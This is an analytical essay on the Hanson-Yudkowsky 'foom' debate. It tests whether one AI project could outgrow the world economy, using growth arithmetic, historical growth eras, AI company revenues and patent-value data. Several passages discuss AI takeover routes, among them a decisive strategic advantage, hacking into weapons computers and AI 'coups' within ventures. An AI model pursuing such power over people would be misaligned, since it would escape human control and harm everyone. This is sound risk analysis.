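# Lumpy versus distributed innovation: the economic case against a local AI takeoff

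## What the two sides disagree about

A local AI takeoff, nicknamed "foom", is a hypothetical event in which one initially small artificial intelligence project quickly grows from ordinary ability to more power than the rest of the world combined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers such an event likely enough to plan for. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, considers it improbable. He argues from the economics of innovation that most progress comes from many small improvements, which are made by many people in different firms and then spread. To overtake the rest of the world, a single project would therefore have to out-invent all of them.

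In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson described the "local explosion" he doubts. In this scenario, a single project uses a tiny fraction of the world's resources to build a single machine, which starts out so weak that one person with the usual tools can normally beat it. Within a short time (weeks, in his example), the machine becomes strong enough to take over the world easily. His doubt does not extend to a project that already owns a large share of the world's computers, needs thirty years, or has a crowd of rivals one step behind it. In the same post, he grants that machines will plausibly become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, that they may greatly raise economic growth, and that the growth may be uneven. He doubts only that it will be as uneven as a local explosion would require.

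### Speed, locality, lumpiness and harm

People who argue about takeoff often conflate four questions. One is how fast AI will change the world, and Hanson expects the change to be fast. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the two men's exchanges, he wrote that past jumps in world growth suggest watching for a transition some time in the next century, lasting several years, to growth 100 to 1,000 times faster. He guessed that the economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, might then double every week to every month. He expects a distributed takeoff, in which AI speeds up growth sharply but many firms and countries share the gains.

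How local a takeoff is depends on how far the leader gets ahead of everyone else, whatever the overall pace. Hanson imagines a large community of AI developers who have real customers, follow common standards and build on each other's work. Even if such a sector grew very quickly, it would be hard to see how one member could leave the others far behind.

Speed and locality do affect each other, though, because leaks and copying take time. When an audience member raised the point at a live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a local lead becomes more likely if one technology speeds up while everything else keeps its old pace. Hanson attributes to Yudkowsky a takeoff lasting weeks, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would work just as well if it lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy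 it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of.

Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. It is one of several causes of locality, meaning a wide gap between the best competitor and the rest. In November 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that widen or narrow this gap, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. The gap widens when a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices, when resources are unequal, and when past wins help with the next one. It narrows when information leaks, standards are shared, and firms depend on each other's parts. An industry can therefore advance through large innovations while competitors stay close together, because secrets get out, or through small ones while one firm pulls far ahead, because each win helps with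 the next. Yudkowsky accepted the factors and proposed more. He gave the most weight to cumulative advantage and to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement.

Brain emulation, software that reproduces a scanned human brain, is an example of how a lump could come without a local winner. Hanson concedes that emulation could produce a sudden gain, since an almost-working emulation is not much use. But he argued in 2011 that if several teams could run emulations at twenty times human speed, and none could do it more cheaply than the others, the economy would grow faster without any team having an advantage.

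The two sides also disagree about harm. A single AI could become dominant without being unfriendly, and Yudkowsky objected when Hanson first wrote as if the two were the same. Yudkowsky worries that a takeoff will go badly by default, because builders with shallow insight will fail to give the system values that survive its changes to itself. A shared takeoff doesn't reassure him either. He told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun each other than that AIs as a group will not outrun humans. Hanson expects AIs to preserve the institutions, such as property rights, that keep the peace among them, and expects the same institutions to protect people. This argument about politics and law is separate from his argument about innovation, so someone could accept everything he says about innovation and still be afraid.

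| Scenario | Pace of change | Who gains the lead | Source of progress | Outcome for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's default case | Fast | One project | A few deep insights | Catastrophe |
| Yudkowsky's hoped-for case | Fast | One project | A few deep insights | Good |
| Hanson's expectation | Fast | No single project | Many small improvements | Mostly good |
| Shared takeoff, as Yudkowsky fears it | Fast | AIs as a group | Large or small steps | Catastrophe |
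| Several firms achieve brain emulation together | Fast | No single project | One large step | Open |
| Gradual progress across the industry | Slow | No single project | Many small improvements | Open |

### The debate of 2008 and its sequels

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on their shared blog from June to December 2008, most heavily in the last two months. James Miller, an economist, and Carl Shulman, who writes on the future of AI, contributed guest posts. Hanson opened the November round with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its founders have picked a set of tools that help improve one another, and they plan to keep the improvements to themselves until their costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

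Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, however good the founding vision, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should fare differently. Yudkowsky thought the feedback would be stronger for AI, because Engelbart's tools did not improve the brains doing the inventing.

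Yudkowsky had not yet set out his case in a form that Hanson could answer, so Hanson wrote it out himself in a post called "AI Go Foom". The argument is that a machine can rewrite all its source code and redesign its hardware, whereas people in practice change their minds only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that concentrates on improving itself can probably do so indefinitely if its capacity has no fixed limit, and it will improve faster as it gets smarter. The system with the faster growth rate eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If the difference in growth rates is large enough, a single computer could go from less than human intelligence to world domination in a few days.

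Yudkowsky offered his own version instead of adopting Hanson's summary, though he admitted he had written it in a rush. It starts from the history of optimisation, his term for the process by which natural selection, and later human thought, produced designs that would almost never arise by chance. He proposed taking any reasonable curves that fit this history and applying them to an AI that uses a large part of its ideas to get better at having ideas. In his version, the resulting curve is flat below some threshold, because the AI is too weak to improve itself much, and rises at a runaway pace above it. The threshold affects how to read the evidence, because Yudkowsky would expect a long record of AI systems that stayed below it and failed to take off. It also makes his claim harder to test in advance than Hanson's summary.

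By December both Hanson and Yudkowsky thought they had found the source of their disagreement. Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", and traced it to the relative weight of a mind's architecture (its most important and least separable features) and its content (its many small, separable features). If content matters more, a lone project has too much to gather. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight. He stated this in a list of positions and said he was leaving out the justifications. People had kept asking Hanson to return to the core of the argument, and the day before Yudkowsky's list appeared, Hanson replied that there was "just not much there".

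Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion (the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky predicts) would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs. The audience was therefore voting on locality, not on when advanced AI would arrive or whether it would be benevolent. Yudkowsky, who spoke for the motion, used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", to describe what he and his colleagues had in mind. Hanson agreed that Yudkowsky might be right and said that somebody should be working on it, but he disputed how likely it was. The audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky beforehand and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards, with twenty fewer people taking a side. Hanson gave his victory little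 weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

MIRI published the collected exchanges in 2013, together with a technical report by Yudkowsky that has a section on local and distributed explosions. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström reviewed the book that October in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013). He said he did not know who was right, though he found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing for most of the book. He noticed that Hanson extends past trends, while Yudkowsky takes mechanisms he thinks he understands and works out what they would do in combination. Häggström thought that Hanson had too few past jumps in growth to extrapolate from, and was also unsure that Yudkowsky had fully answered the Engelbart example. Both criticisms seem fair, and they help to explain why the two men could argue for months without either changing his mind much.

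### Bostrom's version, and the support from economists

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the scenario its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Hanson's post of that year quotes the main steps. A project improves its system until it reaches the "crossover", after which further improvement comes mainly from the system's own actions rather than other people's work. Later the system matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity. Bostrom distinguishes takeoffs lasting minutes to days, months to years, and decades to centuries, and he thinks one of the two shorter kinds is more likely than the longest. He also expects the leading projects to be years or decades apart, as countries were in building nuclear weapons and rockets. The first project would then go through the whole transition alone and gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else.

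So the conclusion depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. A rival three years behind is irrelevant if the takeoff lasts three months, but very relevant if it lasts ten years. Hanson's main objection concerns the length of the takeoff. He points out that the rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can, and that better software will help outsiders write better software too, so he asks what would let one small project innovate so much faster. If the project kept its discoveries to itself, it would deny them to competitors but also give up revenue that might pay for its growth. In a note he added that November, Hanson praised Bostrom's analysis of consequences and policy, but complained that Bostrom gives no argument for expecting foom and assumes that readers find it likely enough to study.

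The complaint has some force, because the passages Hanson quotes and paraphrases rely heavily on the comparison with weapons, and states do not sell bombs to customers the way software firms sell software. But Hanson makes Bostrom's premise a little too easy to attack when he sums it up as a project that takes over the world within a few weeks, since Bostrom's middle category runs to years.

It is hard to say how many economists agree with Hanson. In 2008 he claimed that the vast majority of growth economists would reject growth as fast as Yudkowsky described, but this was his own estimate, not a survey result. When Yudkowsky suggested asking one of them, Hanson proposed his colleague Garett Jones, who liked Hanson's paper on machine intelligence and growth but had never discussed Yudkowsky's ideas with Hanson. The clearest endorsement came from Bryan Caplan, also of George Mason University,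 who agreed on the economics website Econlib (2013) that superintelligence, if it came, would come in a gradual and decentralised way. But Caplan was surprised that Hanson thought superintelligence plausible at all. He observed that very intelligent adults do not keep getting more intelligent, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

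These grounds differ from Hanson's and are weaker. Readers replied under the post that people cannot edit their own brains the way a program can edit its code, and that a process may level off only far above human ability. Caplan returned to the subject in 2016 in a point-by-point answer to Yudkowsky, where he judged that Hanson had won the foom debate. He also thought it plausible that some AIs would be dangerously "un-nice", mainly because governments would deliberately build them that way, but he found this no more frightening than the un-nice governments that already exist. He therefore agrees with Hanson about locality but not about whether superintelligence will come at all.

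### What the argument depends on

Hanson restated his case in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), and Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In the local scenario as Hanson describes it, a small team finds a powerful innovation in the architecture of its AI system. This quickly leads to several related innovations, which together make the system better than the rest of the world combined at innovation, theft, or a mixture of the two. Believers must therefore assume that such a set of innovations exists and that one team can find it first and keep it secret for long enough. Hanson lists fifteen points against them in a single sentence, with few references. A reader objected that the cited works supported much less than Hanson's confident wording implied. Muehlhauser agreed, although he counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of the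 idea.

Theft is a separate issue because arguments about the sources of innovation do not rule out an AI seizing computers or money. Hanson's only answer in this passage is that everyone else is also working to protect what they own.

On innovation, two parts of his case can partly stand in for each other. If rivals copy every discovery within weeks, even an enormous one gives nobody a lasting lead. If all discoveries are small, a project can keep each of them secret and still gain little. The full argument against a local takeoff runs as follows:

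1. The project begins with a tiny share of the world's resources, so it cannot win by size alone.
2. To overtake the world it must improve faster than everyone else put together, and keep this up until it has closed the whole gap.
3. Innovation is rarely lumpy enough for one advance, or a short run of them, to make that possible.
4. Intelligence is no exception, because it consists of many skills and a mass of detailed knowledge, with no simple core that a single insight could improve.
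5. Rivals copy, buy or rediscover the leader's gains before the lead can compound, and a project that isolates itself to prevent this loses income and other people's improvements.
6. When AI begins to speed up AI research, it does so nearly as much for the rest of the world as for the leader.

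## How fast one project must grow to overtake the world

The first two of these premises rest on arithmetic. Let P be the size of the project and W the size of the rest of the world, and suppose that they grow exponentially at steady rates gP and gW. Size can mean output, income or some other resource, so long as it means the same thing for both. After a time t the project has reached P·e^(gP·t) and the rest of the world W·e^(gW·t). The two become equal after a time

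T = ln(W/P) / (gP − gW)

The numerator is the gap, and the denominator is the project's growth rate minus everyone else's, so a project that grows no faster than the world never catches up.

A project 1/100,000 the size of the world economy has to double about 17 times to match it. To do this in four weeks, it must double about every 1.7 days. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so it barely grows in that time. Over longer periods, the project must grow slightly more to make up for the world's own growth.

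| Time to overtake | Doubling time the project needs | Growth rate compared with today's world economy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.7 days | about 3,250 times |
| 1 year | 22 days | about 250 times |
| 2 years | 44 days | about 125 times |
| 10 years | 7 months | about 26 times |
| 30 years | 19 months | about 9 times |

World output in 2025 was about $118 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), which republishes World Bank data. A project that starts at 1/100,000 of that is a business with about $1.2 billion a year, which is not really a brain in a box in a basement. A ten-person team that costs $2 million a year would start some 600 times smaller, but it would need only about nine more doublings, because the time to overtake depends on the logarithm of the gap. Starting size therefore has a fairly small effect. Halving it adds one doubling, while halving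 the project's growth advantage doubles the total time needed.

The project must outgrow a world economy that may itself be speeding up. Suppose AI lets the world economy double every month, and one project doubles every three weeks. The project would need about three years to catch up, during which the world economy would have to double 37 times. This is why Hanson insists that better software helps outsiders too. A gain that raises both growth rates by the same amount leaves T unchanged.

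Growth rates need not be steady. Yudkowsky expects little growth below some threshold and runaway growth above it. With steady or unsteady growth, the project overtakes the world when its growth advantage, added up over the whole period, reaches ln(W/P). Runaway growth could meet this condition in a short final burst. The formula doesn't rule out such a burst, but it does determine how large the burst must be.

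### Hanson's growth eras

To judge whether growth could speed up that much, Hanson looked at how it had sped up before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models the past two million years as a few eras, each with its own steady doubling time. Hanson revised the paper until the end of 2000, and the figures below come from the May 2000 version.

| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, CES version |
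|---|---|---|
| Foraging ("hunting") | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Transition to industry | 58 years | no separate era |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Possible next era | 18 days to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The simple sum adds the eras' growth curves. It needs an extra 58-year era that Hanson found hard to interpret and that seems only to smooth the arrival of industry. The second version, which he preferred, combines old and new output x and y by a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). A higher a makes the switch from old to new sharper. He estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. His explanation is that farming competed with foraging for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow.

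Hanson assumes that the next jump in growth will resemble the earlier ones. In the CES version, growth became about 250 times faster from foraging to farming and about 140 times faster from farming to industry. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by about 140 gives a doubling time of roughly 2.3 weeks for the next era. In the simple-sum version, that doubling time could be anything up to four years, because this version includes the two smaller steps on either side of the 58-year era.

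Hanson's estimates have changed over time. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a mailing-list post from June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, the abstract of the finished paper (Hanson 2000) gave a doubling time "measured in days, not years", which he said the record "weakly suggests". More recently he has settled on a doubling every few months or faster, after a transition of roughly a decade. Months is a reasonable middle estimate, though not one to rely on heavily.

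The data are one reason for caution. Hanson had 54 data points, and the early ones are not measurements of output. The economist Brad De Long estimated past output from other researchers' population estimates, assuming that income per head depends in a simple way on population growth. Hanson replaced the oldest of De Long's figures with two later population estimates. A close fit to such a series is weaker evidence than it looks. The series also contains only two jumps between human eras, a complaint Häggström made as well.

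Other researchers prefer a single curve that accelerates continuously. When Hanson fitted the simplest such curve, a hyperbola, it went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for his model of separate eras. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* also takes the single-curve approach, though it credits Hanson as the first to look at output instead of population. It notes that past slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but says it is impossible to be sure whether the present one will.

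Even so, the historical jumps help put the speed-ups in the first table in perspective. A four-week takeover would require one small project to grow over 3,000 times faster than today's economy, more than ten times the largest jump in Hanson's record. Yudkowsky has said that his argument would work just as well over two years, which would require a speed-up of about 125 times, slightly less than the jump from farming to industry. To reject the two-year version, anyone who accepts Hanson's growth eras has to argue that no single project could have the speed-up to itself, since they already accept that the whole economy once sped up by at least that much.

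### Did the world share in the earlier jumps?

Hanson argues from history against one small project outgrowing the rest of the world. He grants that farming and industry may each have begun with a single underlying innovation, but large parts of the existing world then sped up together, and no tiny part suddenly outgrew the rest. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and thousands of people to operate it. Hanson imagines that someone in the year 1000 who had heard industry was coming, and would involve iron and coal, might instead have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry by himself.

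The industrial record supports him on firms but only partly on countries. Britain industrialised first but never produced more than the rest of the world combined, and no British company came close to doing so. However, industry took decades to spread across Europe, longer to reach Japan, and longer still to reach many other countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how most economies had grown at similarly slow rates for centuries until the industrialising nations pulled away. It uses the comparison to argue for American dominance in AI, so it is not a neutral source, but the divergence itself is not in dispute.

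Hanson's model cannot show this divergence because it treats the world as one economy. In the CES version, industry does not outweigh the older economy until 2020, which is oddly late for a change that began in the eighteenth century. Hanson takes this as a sign that old and new methods complemented each other. But sharp jumps in one country after another would also look like a slow change in the world total.

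The divergence matters more as growth gets faster. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to a cycle race in which a fixed gap in time becomes a widening gap in distance when the riders reach a descent, even if all of them pedal equally hard. If two economies follow the same path one year apart, and each doubles every fifteen years, the leader is about 5 per cent larger. If they double every three months, it is 16 times larger. If they double every 2.3 weeks, as Hanson forecasts for the next era, it is nearly seven million times larger. That forecast makes his case against a local lead more fragile, because followers would have to stay within weeks of the leader rather than years.

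There are already hints of uneven growth. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund finding that 32 countries now account for 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April. The Fund linked this to a divide between countries that benefit from AI and those that do not. But war and high oil prices also pushed several economies into recession, and the countries whose forecasts rose include suppliers of AI hardware such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. Because the boom depends on parts from many countries, it looks more like Hanson's example of an industry than his example of a blacksmith.

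### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country starts much closer to overtaking the rest of the world than a project does. If a country produces a quarter of world output, the rest of the world is three times its size, so the country needs fewer than two doublings relative to everyone else to catch up.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the leading country in AI could do so through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. If countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The essay first argues that the leader pulls further ahead if growth becomes superexponential after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Although the followers are on the same path, the leader reaches each higher growth rate before they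 do.

Suppose an economy's first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, and an equal rival follows the same path one year behind. When the leader finishes its first doubling, it is twice the rival's size. Just over eleven months later, the leader has finished its fifth doubling while the rival is still completing its first, and the ratio is about 17 to 1. This gap opens even if the rival makes no mistakes, but the process has to run for long enough before shortages of materials or energy slow the leader down and let others catch up.

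Forethought's essay concludes that the leading country could end up with more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tries hard to. That condition is demanding, because selling AI abroad speeds up the buyers' growth too, while refusing to sell means giving up income and imports. The essay also leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, which seems a large omission when one country is about to produce more than all the others combined.

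A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* went further. They thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a lead of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong blockade. This was because leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of technology happen at a human pace, while the leader's progress would not. As in Bostrom's comparison, T in the formula has to be shorter than the time the leader can keep its growth advantage to itself.

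None of this work supports the scenario in which a small project in a basement overtakes the world. But it does weaken any claim that economic growth inherently keeps participants roughly level, and the political obstacles to a country's dominance are not part of the economics of innovation.

### AI companies against world output

The leading AI companies are no longer tiny, so we can put actual figures into the formula. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a revenue run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. To convert recent sales into this yearly figure, Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). World output in 2025 was about 1,460 times as large as this run rate, which would have to double between ten and eleven times to match it.

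*The AI Landscape* (2026), a newsletter's summary of Anthropic's prospectus, gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, roughly a tenfold rise each year. World output in 2023 was about 2.6 million times Anthropic's revenue, a gap of 21 doublings. Measured in doublings, the company has covered half of that gap in a little over three years.

If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold each year, and world output in current dollars kept rising by 6 per cent as it did in 2025, revenue would equal world output after about 3.2 years, around the start of 2030. But the date is very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and at that pace it would take about five years to match world output. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its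 IPO* (2026) mentions a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. That implies growth of roughly 70 per cent a year from the October run rate, at which revenue would take about sixteen years to match world output. Tenfold yearly growth would produce nearly twenty times the target revenue by 2028.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If growth stayed at zero, the bottom of the fraction would be negative and the company would slowly fall behind the world. But two months are too few to call a trend, and OpenAI's revenue had risen by nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The same article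 warns that the two companies have historically calculated their revenue differently.

The date of 2030 is not a forecast. As Ehsan notes, Anthropic warns in its own filing that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply. More basically, customers pay out of their incomes, so a company can take over existing spending only until it reaches the limit of what buyers have. After that it can grow only as fast as it makes the whole economy grow. Hanson made the general point in his growth paper that many processes grow much faster than the economy, but almost all of them slow down when the economy's size begins to limit them. The rare exceptions transform the economy itself, and in his history these are the new eras.

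Revenue is also a poor measure of a company's power, which it can overstate or understate. Comparing revenue with gross domestic product overstates a company's share of the economy, because GDP counts only value added, after subtracting what producers buy from each other. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, so about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue went on computing. Amazon and Alphabet sell it computing power and own large stakes in it. It also has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), nearly all for computing and the infrastructure behind it. A company that depends so much on others for its main input is not about to overpower them.

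On the other hand, revenue leaves out anything a company can do but does not sell, such as a laboratory's best system if it is kept for internal research, or a dangerous ability the laboratory holds back. Revenue also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, but that gain adds to the world's side of the comparison.

The figures show that an AI company can grow about 2,000-fold in a few years, which Hanson's theory permits. Anthropic grew by selling to thousands of businesses and raising money from outsiders, while a large rival grew alongside it. Even then, Anthropic's size relative to the world doubled only about every four months. A project that started at 1/100,000 of the world's size would have to double its relative size every 1.7 days to overtake the world in four weeks.

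### Power without output

All these calculations assume that a project must match the output of the rest of the world, but it may be able to gain control with far less. It might use a military advantage to defeat much larger economies, hack into computers to use resources that others paid for, or use political influence to persuade governments to hand over authority. Britain ruled a vast empire without ever producing more than the rest of the world combined. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" requires only enough technological or other advantages to achieve complete world domination, and Forethought calls military dominance the obvious route to it.

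If a project needs only a thousandth of the rest of the world's resources to take control, it must double between six and seven times instead of 17. It could then take over in four weeks by doubling about every four days. This is still very fast, because even a thousandfold reduction in the target removes only ten doublings. An attack that depends on one specific ability, rather than on resources in general, is a harder case for Hanson. A system could find a way into the computers controlling a country's weapons without growing through a series of doublings, so its growth rate is a poor measure of the danger.

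Hanson replies that everyone else is also working to protect what they own. He thinks a system could overtake them only if it were an agent with its own plans and goals, not just a tool with one remarkable skill. It would also have to be better than its rivals in nearly all the areas that matter, and able to coordinate the enormous organisation it had suddenly become. He accepts that some AI ventures will probably suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he expects people as a whole to come through well enough if each venture is only a small part of the world.

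The point about coordination is strong, because holding the world is a bigger task than breaking into it. The comparison with coups is less reassuring. Officers who seize a country usually own very little of it. They take over an army and a government that already exist, so their earlier share of output doesn't show how much they can control afterwards. Hanson's limit on the damage therefore holds only if the coup stays inside the venture where it began. His point about defenders has a similar gap. An attacker needs only one opening that the defenders missed, so the side with more total innovation does not necessarily win.

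## How large single innovations have been

Hanson doubts that one advance, or a short run of them, could supply the 17 or so doublings that a project 1/100,000 the size of the world economy needs. In a 2018 blog post, he wrote that, according to a "vast literature" on innovation, most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations, with occasional exceptions such as nuclear weapons. Much of that literature seems to contradict him, since economists who study patents keep finding that a small minority of inventions earns most of the money.

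### What counts as a large innovation

Economists often measure an innovation by what it earns its owner. They survey patent holders, add up royalties, or look at how long owners pay the annual fees to keep a patent in force. These figures leave out what customers and imitators gain without paying, and improvements that nobody patents. They also depend on the size of the business that uses the idea. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models firms that adapt a general-purpose technology (one with uses in many industries) to their own needs. In the model, similar firms that make only incremental improvements create value in proportion to their existing business. A minor improvement at a huge company can therefore earn more than a much better one at a small company.

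Citations in later papers or patents are easier to collect and exist for almost every field. They measure influence on other writers, which is only loosely related to usefulness. A convenient method may receive more citations than a deeper result, and work that a company keeps secret receives none.

Factory cost records can capture improvements too small to patent. For *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) studied several DuPont plants that made rayon, an artificial fibre, with free access to thirty years of detailed cost data, much of the company's investment data, and many of its staff. He measured how much each source of improvement had contributed to efficiency and found that technical change explained a very high proportion of the gain. This supports Hanson's view that innovation goes on inside ordinary production, away from famous inventions. But the technical change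 could have come from one new machine or from hundreds of adjustments, so its share of the gain doesn't show how lumpy the progress was.

Engineers' records of the fastest, tallest or most powerful machine of its day show jumps most clearly, but they omit what the machine cost and whether anybody needed it.

### What patents and start-ups have earned

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared eight data sets on the rewards from innovation. For two sets, they collected survey and interview evidence on 772 German and 222 American inventions. The owners had all applied for German patents in 1977 and renewed them for the full term, until 1995, at a total cost of 16,075 marks per patent. Owners let worthless patents lapse, so these two sets are missing the least valuable inventions. The other six cover licensed university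 patents, start-ups backed by venture capital, young technology companies on the stock market, and new drugs.

Scherer and his co-authors described each set by a Pareto distribution, N = kV^(−α), where N is the number of innovations worth at least V and k is a constant. The lower α is, the larger the share of total value that comes from the largest innovations. The table gives α for the most valuable quarter or so of each set.

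| Data set | Number of cases | Share of value held by the top 10% | Index α in the upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| American patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard's licensed patents | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities' licensed patents | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups (Horsley Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
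| Companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

A Pareto distribution with α below 1 has no finite mean, so the sample average does not converge as the sample grows. Scherer and Harhoff (2000) concluded in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* that governments should expect many failures and look at the few big successes, and that even a large portfolio of projects will not diversify the risk away.

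Estimates from renewal fees are less extreme. An owner who pays the fee must think the patent is worth at least that much, so the pattern of renewals indicates how values vary. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reproduces figures that Pakes published in 1986, in which the top tenth of patents accounted for 69 per cent of the value in France, 56 per cent in the United Kingdom and 47 per cent in Germany. The bottom half accounted for between 2 and 7 per cent. The German figure is far below the survey's 88 per cent, even though the survey left out patents that owners had dropped. One likely reason is that renewals are a poor measure of the most valuable patents, because an owner pays the same fee whether a patent is worth a million marks or a billion.

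Project failure is not the main reason the rewards are so unequal. Earlier research on 16 companies had found that 57 per cent of projects met their technical goals, that the companies brought 65 per cent of those to market, and that 74 per cent of those earned an adequate return, for an overall success rate of 27 per cent. When Scherer and colleagues simulated firms that faced these odds with equal potential profits, the top tenth took only 24 per cent of the total.

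The companies that had gone public give better evidence. Their share prices moved roughly at random from month to month, but each change multiplied the value reached so far, which over the years pushes a few companies far ahead. Scherer and his co-authors tracked a hypothetical $1,000 for each company from the start of 1983, held in the NASDAQ stock index until the company went public and then in its shares. By the end of 1995 the investment in Adobe was worth $77,565, while those in five companies picked at random clustered below $2,000. In a group of 53 survivors, the index α for the top quarter fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995.

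A large reward need not come from a large initial step, which matters for Hanson's argument. Adobe's value in 1995 reflected its original invention and nine years of further products, sales and luck. Data on rewards therefore overstate how lumpy the underlying ideas are, by an unknown amount.

### Many small innovations or a few valuable ones

The Pareto formula shows how far Hanson and the patent economists really disagree. If α is above 1, an innovation has to be worth p^(−1/α) times the minimum value to reach the top fraction p. The average value above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. Multiplying the number in the top group by their average value, and dividing by the total, gives

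share of the top fraction p = p^(1−1/α)

| Index α | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% |

Hanson's claim that most of the value lies in small innovations is true at α = 1.5, where the bottom nine-tenths of innovations hold slightly more than half of the value, but false at α = 1.1, where the top 1 per cent alone hold two-thirds. Most of the measured tails are heavier still. Hanson could answer that patents leave out countless small improvements, and the evidence from Hollander's factories makes this a reasonable point. But his claim doesn't fit the data on patented inventions.

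His argument against a local takeoff needs only a narrower claim, though, which is that no single innovation is large relative to the world economy. If there are a million innovations, even the top 1 per cent are ten thousand separate advances, and different firms will own them. The patent data support the narrower claim. The German survey contained one patent worth about a billion marks, and Scherer and his co-authors assumed an average of $200 million to $250 million for the most valuable American ones. A billion dollars is about 1/118,000 of world output in 2025. Even if a patent worth that much to its owner were worth a hundred times as much to society, its value would be less than a tenth of one per cent of that year's output.

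A billion-dollar patent might nearly double the income of a project that starts with $1.2 billion a year, though only for one year. But each further doubling requires twice as much added income as the one before, and the seventeenth requires about 65,000 times as much as the first. Ordinary large innovations could therefore help a project with its first doublings but would hardly matter for the last ones.

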